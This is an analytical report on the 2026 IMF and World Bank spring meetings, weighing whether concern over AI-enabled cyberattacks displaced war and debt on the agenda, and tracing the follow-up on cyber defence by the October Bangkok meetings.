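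OpenAI has also moved on from GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a successor, which began on 7 May, three weeks after the spring meetings. By November Anthropic was comparing Mythos 5.2 with a still newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Cyber.

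## Whether AI displaced war and debt on the agenda

The Financial Times report of 17 April, which The Irish Times also ran, described the danger from new AI models as "all many people wanted to talk about" in Washington. Policymakers had expected to discuss the war, private credit and government debt, and Mythos had apparently taken their place. Bloomberg reported on 14 April that fears about Anthropic's models had "dominated conversations" at the meetings, but on 16 April it reported that the war had "dominated the talks", while Mythos "added a layer of dread". The trade publication Capacity was closer to Bloomberg's first account, writing that the conversation "kept returning" to AI and cyber threats.

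These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A finance minister could discuss an emergency loan in the morning and Mythos at lunch, and two reporters who met that minister at different times would file different stories. But the claim that AI pushed war and debt off the agenda goes further than either story, because an agenda consists of papers, sessions and decisions. If AI did displace war and debt, there should be some evidence of it, such as a rewritten text, a cancelled session or a loan that governments postponed.

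### The IMF's April reports

The IMF's three main reports came out that week, but they offer little evidence of Mythos's effect because the staff had nearly finished them before Anthropic announced it. The Fund's executive directors discussed all three on 6 April, the day before the announcement. According to the IMF's summary (2026), the directors discussed AI as an investment boom that might end badly and as a source of productivity. The reports are still useful as a record of the meetings' initial agenda.

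The war came first on the agenda. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027, down from about 3.4% in the two previous years. It called this a "reference forecast" instead of the usual baseline because the war was changing too fast to settle on one set of assumptions. The forecast assumes that the disruption fades by the middle of 2026. Without the war, the forecast for 2026 would have been 3.4%.

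They also worked out two worse cases. If energy prices rose further and stayed high, growth would fall to 2.5% in 2026 and inflation would reach 5.4%, compared with 4.4% in the reference forecast. If the fighting also did more damage to energy infrastructure, growth would drop to about 2% and inflation would pass 6% by 2027. Emerging and developing economies would suffer almost twice as much as rich ones. The report's summary covers AI as a risk to markets, if investors come to expect less profit from it, and as a possible boost to growth, but does not cover cyber risk.

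The *Global Financial Stability Report* (GFSR) was also about the war. Its preface gives 13 March as the cut-off date for most of the information, according to the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026), and the contents list has no heading on cyber risk. Global share prices had fallen by 8% since February, and governments were paying much more to borrow. The executive summary, in the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East*, sets out six ways in which falling markets could turn into a financial crisis. AI is part of two of them:

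- Companies with heavy debts might default on private loans if AI undercuts their business. Software makers are the main worry.
- A long war might slow the boom in AI investment and reduce the value of the companies that depend on it.

The second risk involves AI-related capital spending. The staff cited a projection of $3.4 trillion by 2029 and expected ten very large technology companies to account for 70% of it. Some of these companies are also one another's customers, investors and lenders, so trouble at one could spread quickly to the rest. The IMF staff thought the risk to financial stability was contained for the time being. Reuters' *IMF warns Middle East war driving up financial stability risks* (2026) also put the war first, and then listed AI companies among the borrowers that might struggle if credit became scarcer.

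The foreword by Adrian, the IMF counsellor, is the only part of the report that he could have changed after hearing about Mythos. It mentions the two-week ceasefire in the war, which the parties announced no earlier than 7 April, so he finished it on or after the day of Anthropic's announcement. The foreword discusses AI only as an investment that could raise debt and tie financial firms more closely together. This is weak evidence, since a foreword introduces a report that others have already written. A week later, he added the cyber warning in person at the end of his opening statement to the press.

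The third report, the *Fiscal Monitor*, is about debt. Public debt worldwide reached just under 94% of GDP in 2025, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026), and the staff expected it to reach 100% in 2029, a year earlier than they had projected in April 2025. Governments were borrowing 2.2% of world GDP a year even before paying interest, and the staff expected that figure to fall by about half a percentage point by 2031, too little to stop the debt ratio from rising. Bart Piasecki of the Atlantic Council pointed out that interest costs had also risen, from 2% of world GDP to nearly 3% in four years. The summary of the *Fiscal Monitor* mentions neither AI nor cyber risk.

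### The committees' statements

The IMFC's text is a better test than the staff reports because its members agreed on it on 17 April, ten days after Anthropic's announcement and at the end of the week of the meetings. The chair's introduction and the first paragraph of Aljadaan's *Chair’s Statement Fifty-Third Meeting of the IMFC* are mostly about the war, which the members called "a major new global shock". A long paragraph further down deals with debt. The members mentioned AI in only part of one sentence, where they promised to watch more closely for "systemic risks stemming from artificial intelligence, non-bank financial institutions, and digital assets". They did not mention cyber risk or Mythos.

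The committee had made the same promise six months earlier in almost the same words (Aljadaan, 2025, *Chair’s Statement Fifty-Second Meeting of the IMFC*), so the April version was not a response to Mythos. The drafters' only change to the list in April was to spell out "AI" as "artificial intelligence". But they rewrote the opening to deal with the war, so they could update the text for a new event when members wanted them to.

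The silence on Mythos may have other causes. Members had to agree on every sentence, and they were getting on badly. This was the eighth time that the committee had failed to issue a joint communiqué, according to the Bretton Woods Project, which blamed growing rivalry between the largest shareholders. Martin Mühleisen, a former IMF chief of staff writing for the Atlantic Council, described even the chair's statement as agreed but not endorsed by all members. When members are this divided, repeating an old clause is easier than negotiating a new one about an American company's model. The statement is therefore good evidence that Mythos did not become formal business, but ministers may still have discussed the model in the room, as Canada's Champagne said they had.

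Svantesson chaired the Development Committee's meeting on 16 April. That same day she told Bloomberg about the danger of combining AI with unpredictable leadership. *Chair's Statement* (Svantesson, 2026) covers the war, jobs, private investment and help for poor countries, but doesn't mention AI or cyber risk. This doesn't contradict her remarks to Bloomberg, because in the statement she was reporting what most members thought about development, not her own concerns as Sweden's finance minister.

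The IMF's *Global Policy Agenda* of 15 April, with its single mention of cyber risk, also starts with the war.

| Text | How AI appears | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| *World Economic Outlook*, summary | A risk to markets and a source of growth | Not mentioned |
| GFSR, summary and foreword | Investment, debt and a threat to some borrowers | Not mentioned |
| *Fiscal Monitor*, summary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
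| *Global Policy Agenda* | Growth, jobs and inequality; a topic for financial assessments | One mention |
| IMFC chair's statement | Part of one sentence, carried over from October 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Development Committee chair's statement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### The programme and the press briefings

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Georgieva said the coming week would focus on "how best to weather this latest shock", meaning the war (IMF, 2026). The official programme followed that plan. A roundtable on government debt met as scheduled on Wednesday 15 April, and the two committees met on Thursday and Friday. No published account of the week mentions the organisers cancelling, shortening or changing a session to make room for Mythos.

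The early-warning meeting that Svantesson mentioned is the only closed session for which a minister said beforehand that AI would come up. At the ministers' breakfast on the Friday, Bessent could have briefed other governments on Mythos but talked about stablecoins instead.

The press briefings, except Adrian's, also suggest that AI did not displace war and debt. Adrian discussed AI and cybersecurity at his briefing on 14 April. No journalist asked Georgieva about AI at hers the next day, perhaps because they felt Adrian had already dealt with the subject. Her own remarks, in the IMF's *Managing Director Press Briefing* (2026), were about the war, debt and the loans members might need.

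At the closing briefing on 17 April, Aljadaan and Georgieva talked about the war, reform of the Fund and lending, according to the summary in the IMF's *International Monetary and Financial Committee Press Briefing* (2026). The trust through which the IMF lends cheaply to its poorest members still needed money from richer ones, and Georgieva told reporters who wanted to help vulnerable countries to "write about that". She evidently thought the trust was getting too little attention, but she didn't name any subjects that she thought were overcovered.

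### What participants heard

Josh Lipsky, a former IMF adviser at the Atlantic Council, wrote on 12 April that the meetings "weren't supposed to be about oil and war". According to Lipsky, the planned subjects were high public debt, strains in private credit and the effect of AI on jobs, but the war "derailed" the agenda. His account is almost the reverse of the Financial Times report, because he counted AI among the subjects that had been displaced.

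Lipsky compared the week with what delegates would have discussed if the war had not broken out at the end of February, while the Financial Times compared it with what they expected in early April, when the war was already the main subject. Both accounts can be right if the war became the main subject in March and Mythos then displaced some of the discussion of it in April.

By 16 April Lipsky was calling the mood among ministers "shock fatigue". He wrote that every one of their meetings in the past four years had coincided with an emergency, so they never got to the slower problems of debt, AI and climate change. In its closing remarks the next day, the Atlantic Council similarly complained that there had been many questions about tariffs, energy and the crisis, and very few answers.

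Nicole Goldin, another of the council's experts, wrote on the last day that AI had "loomed large" over official and unofficial conversations. She was thinking mostly of developing economies, where AI might help farmers, diagnose patients and collect taxes, or might destroy office jobs and widen inequality. Her note mentions cybersecurity once, in a list of problems that weak regulators may find hard to manage. It therefore supports the Financial Times less than it first seems to, because delegates could have discussed AI in this sense all week without hearing of Mythos.

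Other participants picked out other themes. Mühleisen thought the unofficial theme was that governments were running out of money to absorb shocks. Goldin herself had called debt a "defining fault line" of the meetings the day before. *Risk management, renewables and a rocky road ahead* (Tedeneke, 2026), a World Economic Forum article that does not mention AI, reports that a recurring question was what companies' ability to adjust so quickly to the war meant for the institutions that manage risk for the whole system, and for countries with less room to adapt.

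Thousands of people were in Washington, so nobody could follow more than a small part of the week, and all these writers mixed with people who shared their interests. Nearly all the officials and executives the Financial Times quoted were central bankers, bank supervisors or bankers. Their job is to keep banks safe, and many of them may well have wanted to talk only about Mythos. An official who had come to renegotiate an African government's debts would have had very different conversations.

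### What governments decided on war and debt

The response to the war grew during the week. Lipsky reported that the number of countries likely to need IMF help rose from about five to twelve within days. Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, had said the week before that the Bank might have to find $25 billion to $30 billion. By 15 April he put the figure at up to $100 billion over fifteen months. Georgieva expected members to ask the IMF for $20 billion to $50 billion, on top of the 39 lending programmes it already had.

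Tedeneke put the two institutions' combined pledge at up to $150 billion, which matches the upper ends of the two ranges. "Pledge" overstates the IMF's part, which was Georgieva's estimate of demand. Each country would still have to agree on a programme with the Fund before receiving any money. Even so, the planned response to the war grew while Mythos was supposedly dominating the meetings.

Progress on debt was modest. The Global Sovereign Debt Roundtable, which brings together borrowers and creditors, met on 15 April and issued an updated guide to restructuring, which means renegotiating debts that a country can't repay. According to Goldin, the participants saw more clearly that restructurings take too long, that some debts stay hidden, and that countries can't be sure of getting the same treatment as others. The same day, a group of debtor governments, which had long been less organised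 than their creditors, launched a Borrowers' Platform to share experience and speak with a stronger voice.

The IMFC also adopted principles on quotas, the shares that determine how much each country pays into the Fund, how many votes it has and how much it can borrow. Aljadaan presented this as the first such reform in over 15 years, though the principles only guide later negotiations. On 16 April the Fund resumed relations with Venezuela after a seven-year break.

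Governments left several things undone, which is where an effect of AI might show. The clearest delay was over a loan to Ukraine. The IMF and the Ukrainian delegation postponed the first review of the $8.1 billion loan until June, which held up a payment of $686 million. Charles Lichfield of the Atlantic Council says they did so because Ukraine had missed all three conditions due in the first quarter, which concerned nominations to the boards of state-owned banks, exemptions from value-added tax and the appointment of a customs chief.

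The World Bank also ended a review of its shareholdings without redistributing any. A document for the Development Committee attributed this to a lack of support for issuing new shares, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 Wrap-up* (2026). IMF members had agreed in December 2023 to increase quotas by 50%, but the increase was still waiting for the US Congress to approve the American share. The committee asked for an end to that delay in both October 2025 and April 2026, using the phrase "with no further delay" each time.

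None of the published accounts attributes any of these delays to AI, and each delay has a better explanation. AI could also have had subtler effects, since a minister who spends an hour on Mythos has an hour less for Zambia's creditors, and officials rarely say publicly that they ran out of time. But showing that this happened would require identifying a decision it affected, and nobody has done so yet.

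### What poorer countries and campaigners found missing

Many delegates were concerned about the war's effects on food and fuel. Adelaide Matlanyane, Lesotho's finance minister, told a panel of African ministers that the war had put "extraordinary pressures" on public finances and prices in small, open economies like hers. The World Food Programme warned that up to 45 million more people could fall into acute hunger. The governments of low-income countries were already spending an average of more than 15% of their revenue on interest before the war raised import costs.

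The Group of Twenty-Four wanted the IMF to do much more than lend:

- create new Special Drawing Rights, a reserve asset that the Fund distributes to its members, and target them at countries in need;
- sell some of its gold to refill the trust that relieves poor countries' debts after disasters;
- review early the surcharges it adds to the cost of some loans.

Campaign groups went further in a letter of 15 April, which asked all lenders to suspend debt payments from countries hit by the attacks or by rising food and energy prices and called for a United Nations convention on debt. Neither request appears in the text the IMFC agreed two days later.

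The Bretton Woods Project blames this mainly on how power is distributed in the two institutions. The United States and Europe hold an outsized share of the votes, while the V20, a group of climate-vulnerable countries with 1.7 billion people, has very little say. The American government was using its influence to make the institutions do less on climate and social issues. In the project's view, IMF staff also still favour spending cuts over investment too often. Parts of this are disputable, and the project has long campaigned against such policies. But it would have had good reason to complain if a banking scare had pushed poor countries aside, and its long account of the week does not mention AI.

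Some people thought the war was drawing attention away from debt. Piasecki wrote on 14 April that Georgieva's warning about public debt, in her speech of 9 April, had gone largely unnoticed because the headlines were all about the war. Jeremy Mark, a former IMF adviser, asked delegates to "spare a thought" for the debts of developing countries, which the war was making harder to pay by raising fuel prices. He doubted that the debt roundtable, which suits calmer times, could handle the scale of the problem.

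Poorer countries also had worries about AI, but these had little to do with Mythos. More than three-quarters of people in low-income developing countries have no internet access and about a quarter lack reliable electricity, according to Amin Mohseni-Cheraghlou of the Atlantic Council. He warned that these countries could miss out on AI's benefits without such basics.

### Where Mythos may have taken time from something else

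Private credit is the subject most likely to have lost attention to Mythos. This is a guess, because none of the reports from Washington compares the attention the two subjects received. The Financial Times and Lipsky both listed private credit among the topics delegates had expected to discuss, and central bankers and financial supervisors, who had to deal with Mythos, also do much of the work on private credit. Investors were pulling more money out of some private credit funds, and the IMF staff's stress tests showed that defaults could more than double if interest rates rose sharply or companies' earnings fell steeply. A supervisor who spent the week asking American colleagues about Mythos had less time to discuss these problems.

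Emergency loans and debt restructurings mostly involve people other than supervisors, such as the IMF's country teams, debt offices in finance ministries and creditors. They could continue that work while supervisors worried about Mythos. This division of labour probably explains why Mythos was discussed so widely but had so little effect on the decisions.

The Financial Times report is therefore believable as a description of what regulators and bankers were saying to one another, but too broad for the meetings as a whole. The evidence best fits Bloomberg's account of 16 April, in which the war dominated the official business and Mythos was a new, added fear. AI did not displace war and debt on the agenda, though the war may have displaced debt that week.

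## What became of the April proposals by October

Officials in Washington made four broad proposals in April: countries should cooperate on cyber defence, governments should create a framework for powerful AI models, supervisors should prepare for attacks, and those who understood the threat should share what they knew. By the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok in October, governments and supervisors had started on three of the proposals but finished none, and there was no sign that anyone had begun to build an international framework for the models.

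| Proposal | State by mid-October 2026 | Main step so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation on cyber defence | Begun | The G7 approved joint exercises on attacks that use advanced AI |
| Framework for powerful models | Not begun internationally | The US arranged to test new models before their release |
| Preparation by supervisors | Begun | European, British and Japanese authorities pressed or tested their banks |
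| Sharing information | Begun | The G7 agreed in May to exchange more among its experts |

It is hard to say how much of this came from the April meetings, because governments were also reacting to Mythos itself and some of the work had started years earlier. One small sign of a link is that the June paper by Adrian and colleagues cites Georgieva's CBS interview.

### The IMF's analysis of 7 May

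Less than three weeks after the spring meetings, IMF officials explained in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) how an AI-assisted attack could grow into a financial crisis. They argued that most banks depend on the same operating systems, cloud services and payment networks, so a flaw in one of these affects hundreds of banks. They were worried about "correlated failures", in which many institutions break down at once for the same reason.

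They named the effects that could follow but did not describe every link between them. Filled in with the ordinary mechanics of a bank run, the sequence goes roughly like this:

1. Attackers use a model to find a flaw in widely used software and exploit it before banks have installed a repair. Several banks lose important services on the same day.
2. Customers cannot make payments. Those who can still withdraw their money do so, and other banks stop lending to the victims because they cannot tell how bad the damage is. The victims now have trouble funding themselves.
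3. Theft, repairs, compensation and lost business eat into the victims' capital. If the losses look large enough, creditors begin to doubt that a bank's assets still cover its debts, which is a doubt about its solvency.
4. Banks that need cash sell bonds and other assets in a hurry. Prices fall, and institutions that the attackers never touched lose money on the same assets.

The IMF officials also pointed out that banks share digital infrastructure with energy and telecommunications companies, so an attack on one industry may spread to another. A bank can't do much business while its telecoms supplier is down, even if its own computers are undamaged.

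The analysis is a reasoned scenario, and its text doesn't estimate how likely such a crisis is or how much it would cost. Its description of what Mythos could do repeats Anthropic's. The officials referred to IMF analysis of extreme losses from cyber incidents, probably the Fund's 2024 study of more than 170,000 incidents. Those incidents all happened before Mythos existed, so they can show what a very large loss does to a company but not how much more likely AI has made one.

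In June, Adrian and colleagues added data from the website Zero Day Clock, which measures the time between a flaw's public disclosure and the first confirmed attack that uses it. That time had shortened markedly in recent years, and attackers were striking much more often on or before the day of disclosure. This supports the officials' point that banks have less time to install repairs. But the data go back to 2018, and the trend was under way well before Mythos, so AI models of its kind cannot be the main cause.

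The IMF officials thought two things limited the danger for the time being: few people could use such models, and specialised financial software was harder to attack than open-source programs because its code is closed. They expected both protections to weaken quickly. OpenAI had already tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber to analyse programs without their source code, which strongly supported their view on closed software.

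The officials assumed that some attacks would succeed, so they wanted banks to invest in controls that stop an intruder from moving through a network, though they acknowledged that these are often costly and complex. They advised supervisors to run cyber stress tests, check that boards oversee cyber risk, and examine how trouble might spread between institutions as well as each bank's own defences. They also said governments and companies should share threat intelligence and plan their response together. They saw a large role for AI in defence, especially if developers use it to remove flaws before releasing software.

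Much of this repeated what Adrian had told reporters on 14 April, but the explanation of why a finance minister should care about a software flaw was new. The officials asked for stronger international coordination without proposing a new institution or setting a deadline. Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026), an AFP report, mentioned Georgieva's April warning alongside the analysis. The officials themselves referred to the release of Mythos but not to the spring meetings.

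### Cooperation on cyber defence

Georgieva was blunter in June, when she presented the Fund's annual review of the euro-area economy in Brussels. According to Stan, she said models like Mythos could find flaws with a speed and scale that had been unthinkable, and that in the wrong hands "that same capacity can be used to destroy the financial system". She did not say there how likely this was, but she called another AI risk, a collapse of the investment boom, a low-probability event with a very high impact.

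Georgieva was more specific about money, telling governments to "recognize that patching costs money" and leave room for it in their budgets. A software company may provide a patch for free, but the bank or ministry has to test it, schedule downtime and pay the people who do the work. Some old systems no longer get patches and have to be replaced. Governments were short of money for this even in Europe. The IMF expected the euro area to grow by only 0.9% in 2026, half a percentage point less than before the war, and Georgieva complained that 80% of government measures to help households with energy costs did not follow the Fund's advice to be temporary and targeted.

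Poorer countries have even less to spend, and Georgieva said that advanced economies "have to figure out a way to help the developing world" protect itself. She argued that this was in their own interest, because attackers would use any big weakness in a connected system. She also said that there is no world cybersecurity organisation and that she found it hard to imagine one in the current geopolitical climate.

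The cooperation that did take place was mostly within the G7. On 18 May its Cyber Expert Group completed an exercise that simulated a large attack on all seven countries at once (U.S. Treasury, 2026). Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market regulators practised coordinating their response, recovery and public communication. The group also adopted a long-term plan to hold such exercises more often.

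This was close to what Adrian had asked for in April, but the spring meetings probably did little to bring it about. The exercise built on one from 2024, and officials are unlikely to have organised a simulation across seven countries in the month after the meetings. The Treasury's announcement doesn't mention the meetings, and it mentions AI only when it names an earlier statement by the group.

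In early July, Japan's finance minister, Katayama, wanted to act as a bridge between the United States and Europe at G7 finance meetings, according to Adnkronos' *Japan’s Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI Defense Standards* (2026). She accepted that the United States was at the top of an established AI hierarchy. She worried that attackers might one day exploit advanced models released by Chinese companies, and wanted Japan, the United States and Europe to prepare for this together.

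The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met again in Bangkok on 15 October. Katayama told reporters that their deputies had been discussing "tabletop exercises on frontier AI" and that the ministers had now approved them. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented emergency and decide what they would do at each stage. The finance authorities will use the results to test their existing procedures and revise their manuals, according to *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Private banks may take part in some of the exercises.

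A tabletop exercise can reveal that two central banks each expect the other to warn the public, or that nobody has the authority to suspend a payment system at night. Finding out whether a bank's software would withstand an attack requires testing the software itself, preferably with a model as capable as the attackers'. G7 officials had not announced a date for the exercises by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

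Neither Katayama nor the Japanese official who described the plan linked these exercises, in the published reports, to the private G7 discussion of AI on 15 April, exactly six months earlier. The reports from Bangkok also don't mention the common defence standards that Katayama had talked about in July.

### Sharing information about the threat

The G7 took its clearest step on information sharing in Paris in May. On the first day of the meeting, Katayama briefed her counterparts on Mythos and on forthcoming models from OpenAI and Google, and stressed the need for prompt patching, according to the Japanese FSA's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). Jiji Press' *G7 Expresses Concern over Rising Interest Rates* (2026) reported that evening that the ministers had agreed to share information and draw up "concrete measures" against AI cyberattacks. The next day Katayama announced a more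 modest agreement on expert exchanges and best practices.

It did not require governments to tell each other about particular flaws. Stan reported in June that euro-area finance ministers had demanded access to Mythos after learning that no EU institution could see what it found.

The FSB was gathering broader information on how financial firms use AI and where that makes them vulnerable. Adrian and colleagues report that in October 2025 the FSB recommended collecting this information through surveys, contact with firms and data sharing. They also report that its 2026 programme includes reviews of national cyber defences and updated principles for cyber resilience, but they do not connect any of this work with the April meetings.

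Countries outside the G7 had gained less by October. They could read the IMF's advice and a September paper from the Bank for International Settlements, *When machines attack* (2026), which calls the newest models a game changer because they reduce the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated attack requires. But general publications can't replace timely warnings about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In July, Adrian's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) still listed better sharing of information on threats and defences among the things authorities should do.

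### Preparation by supervisors

Supervisors had made more progress on their own banks, where they need no foreign government's agreement. Adrian wrote that the ECB and the Bank of England had extended their resilience rules to cover important outside suppliers, including AI and cloud companies. Japanese authorities had worked with large institutions to assess how ready those institutions were for AI-driven attacks. He also cited a BIS survey in which most central banks said they were using, or planned to use, generative AI to detect and respond to threats.

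Adrian warned that supervisors could make matters worse by favouring a short list of approved AI providers. If every bank in a country defends itself with the same model, an attacker who learns what that model misses can use that gap against all of them. This is awkward for those who had spent the spring asking for Mythos. Access would have helped European banks find flaws in their systems, but supervisors would not want a whole banking system to depend on one company's product, particularly one that the American government could switch off.

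In Venice on 17 June, Lagarde said the ECB had put 109 banks through a cyberattack scenario and that most of the weaknesses it found had since been dealt with. She said she would now write to the banks' chief executives to make sure they were ready for AI attacks and understood that resilience takes serious investment. The Next Web's *ECB’s Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026) called the scenario an "AI-powered" attack, but Bloomberg's account, which Investor.bg's *Кристин Лагард* carried in Bulgarian, describes only a severe cyberattack. Bloomberg's version is more likely to be right, because the ECB ran a cyber stress test on 109 banks in 2024, long before Mythos. If Lagarde meant that test, its results are some evidence of how well the banks could recover from an attack, but it was not a response to the new models.

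The ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, took place two weeks later. Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, said AI came up in every discussion, even those on immigration and climate, and attracted more attention than Kevin Warsh, who was attending for the first time as chairman of the Federal Reserve. As in Washington, the official programme gave a different impression. Lagarde (2026) opened the forum with a speech on monetary policy, *Back to basics in an uncertain environment*.

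Much of the talk about AI in Sintra was also not about cyberattacks. Adrian's prepared remarks dealt with two questions, whether the high valuations of AI companies threaten the financial system and how AI is changing the business of finance. Other speakers worried about:

- trading algorithms that learn to coordinate on manipulating prices, creating bubbles and then crashes;
- AI systems that decide who gets a loan in ways a supervisor cannot explain;
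- mass unemployment if AI succeeds, and wasted investment if it disappoints.

Two speakers took up cyber defence. Adrian said the worst attacks often go for "the weakest link", and the discussion turned to how expensive it would be for smaller firms and poorer countries to protect themselves. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggested something like deposit insurance for cyberattacks and asked whether the system needed a way for one institution "to pick up another’s basic functions during disruption".

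Her idea addresses the second stage of the IMF's scenario, when customers lose access to their money and panic. If a neighbouring bank could let them pay their rent and buy food for a week, fewer of them would try to withdraw everything. This would be hard to arrange, because the neighbour would need the legal authority to pay out and a recent copy of the other bank's accounts in a form its own systems could read. The neighbour would also have to be working, and a flaw in shared software might disable both banks on the same morning, which is the case that worried the IMF. A backup on different software would be safer, but somebody would have to pay for it even in years when nothing goes wrong.

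By October the Bank of England was working with banks on what a deputy governor called deep cyber-recovery options. On the day the G7 met in Bangkok, the deputy governor said banks could no longer assume that their defences were immune to AI-enabled attacks. It is unclear from the published report whether the work includes Breeden's proposal. The emphasis on recovery matches the IMF's advice in May, though others also gave it.

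Lagarde was still trying to persuade banks to spend. Asked at an event in Bangkok on 14 October whether AI worried her as a risk to financial stability, she said banks should be encouraged to invest in cybersecurity. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Banche* reported that she also wanted Europe to join the AI transformation and direct its savings into AI investment. In Washington, "be prepared" had been easy advice to give. By autumn the discussion had moved on to who would pay, and there was no general answer.

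### A framework for powerful models

In April Lagarde had said that no governance framework existed for models like Mythos. In Venice she pointed to nuclear treaties as an example of what one might look like. The world learned from nuclear technology that restraint must be agreed and never taken for granted, she said, according to ANSA's *Lagarde, dall'Ia rischi gravi per il sistema finanziario, l'Ue reagisca*. She said that even during the Cold War, bitter rivals signed non-proliferation treaties and accepted independent checks because the alternative was worse for everyone. She did not think AI had reached that point yet, but she argued that governments should start building such a framework before they need it.

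She cited Mythos's test results and the thousands of flaws it had found as reasons for them to hurry. She said the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it had fallen "from months to minutes". This claim is stronger than Anthropic's example of an exploit written overnight, though even that is fast enough to cause a bank trouble.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is a fair reply to the regulators who said in April that the major powers were too hostile to coordinate. The United States and the Soviet Union were more hostile, yet they signed nuclear treaties. Key4biz's *Lagarde (Bce): "Assicuriamoci che AI non diventi crisi finanziaria"* quotes Lagarde as saying that keeping the most dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands is in everyone's interest, and those treaties relied on a similar common interest.

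The comparison is weak on verification. An inspector can count missiles and weigh uranium, but a finished AI model is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy. Inspectors might find it easier to monitor the large data centres where companies train the most powerful models. Governments also owned the missiles and could promise to limit them, whereas private companies own the leading models, so each government would first need authority over its own developers.

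The United States moved in that direction on 5 May, when it announced a policy change giving it access to technology companies' new models to evaluate them before release. AFP reported this in the same story as the IMF's analysis but did not suggest that the spring meetings had prompted it. AFP also did not say whether the government could stop a release based on its findings or would share them with anyone else.

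The American arrangement changed little for other countries. Their supervisors still depended on what Washington and the companies chose to tell them, and the export controls in June showed how abruptly that could change. Adrian and colleagues recommended that governments make it easier to compare their safety evaluations of AI models' hacking ability, autonomy and potential for misuse, and agree on basic safeguards so that security does not depend on the least careful country. These steps would be a sensible first stage of the framework that Bloomberg's sources described after the April G7 meeting. No account of the Bangkok meetings mentions ministers taking them up.

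Lagarde did not expect quick results either. In Venice she said the world would eventually need global governance, and told Europe to take the measures already within its reach, including careful supervision and a single European capital market. Neither would restrain AI developers, but European governments could do both without the agreement of the United States or China.

### AI, war and debt in Bangkok

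The IMF had been preparing to discuss AI and cyber risk in Bangkok for months. In June *Road to Bangkok 2026* (2026), a preview in Thailand's The Nation, listed stronger cyber resilience and the economic effects of AI among the Fund's concerns. A key agenda item was a "Bangkok Blueprint" against cyber-enabled fraud. Fraudsters mostly trick people into handing over money, so a plan against them would do little about an attacker who exploits a flaw in a bank's software. The two problems overlap where criminals use AI to write convincing messages or imitate a voice.

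During the week of the meetings, the IMF warned that an AI-enabled attack on a critical service of a financial institution could undermine confidence. On 17 October, the IMFC's chair, Aljadaan, issued a vaguer statement, which said that "advanced intelligence technologies" had helped investment and trade but also carried risks. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, ‘advanced intelligence’ risks* (2026), noted that the statement did not mention artificial intelligence by name.

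A senior US Treasury official told Reuters that the United States had been pressing other members to call the technology "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name. Aljadaan said all members had agreed on the final language, so the odd phrase looks like a compromise between that name and "artificial intelligence". Anyone who searches the statement for "artificial intelligence" will find nothing and may conclude that the committee ignored the subject.

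It had given AI somewhat more weight than in April, when members promised only to monitor it, along with nonbank lenders and digital assets. In October they said that the uncertain impact of these technologies, together with rising bond yields in major economies, "could amplify macro-financial vulnerabilities". Bond yields are the interest rates governments pay to borrow, and when they rise in rich countries, heavily indebted countries usually have to pay more too. The members were treating AI as a risk on the same scale as expensive debt. But the passages Reuters quoted are about the economy and markets, and they contain no mention of cyberattacks and no promise to act on AI.

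War and debt were still the members' first concerns. They mainly asked for more support for countries short of money because of wars and high energy prices. They warned that further conflict could disrupt trade routes, push up commodity prices and worsen energy and food shortages, and the statement discussed inflation in the same terms. They committed to supporting countries that carry out reforms and deal with their debt problems. Several members had also given assurances of funding for the trust that lends cheaply to poor countries, which Georgieva had asked reporters to write about in April.

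AI was therefore more visible in Bangkok than in the official texts from Washington, but it ranked below the war and debt in the committee's business. It was again the G7 ministers who dealt with the cyber threat. Katz's prediction in April that cyber risk would be essential to the international agenda in the following months was partly right. Cyber risk was on the G7's agenda in both May and October, although the ministers agreed only to talk more and to rehearse.

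Lagarde went further after the meetings, saying in Frankfurt on 20 November that cyber threats made worse by increasingly sophisticated AI agents might be the biggest immediate challenge facing finance, according to a Reuters report in C-Level Folha's *Lagarde, do BCE, diz que ameaças cibernéticas ampliadas pela IA são sua principal preocupação* (2026). She called on policymakers to pay more attention to the subject.
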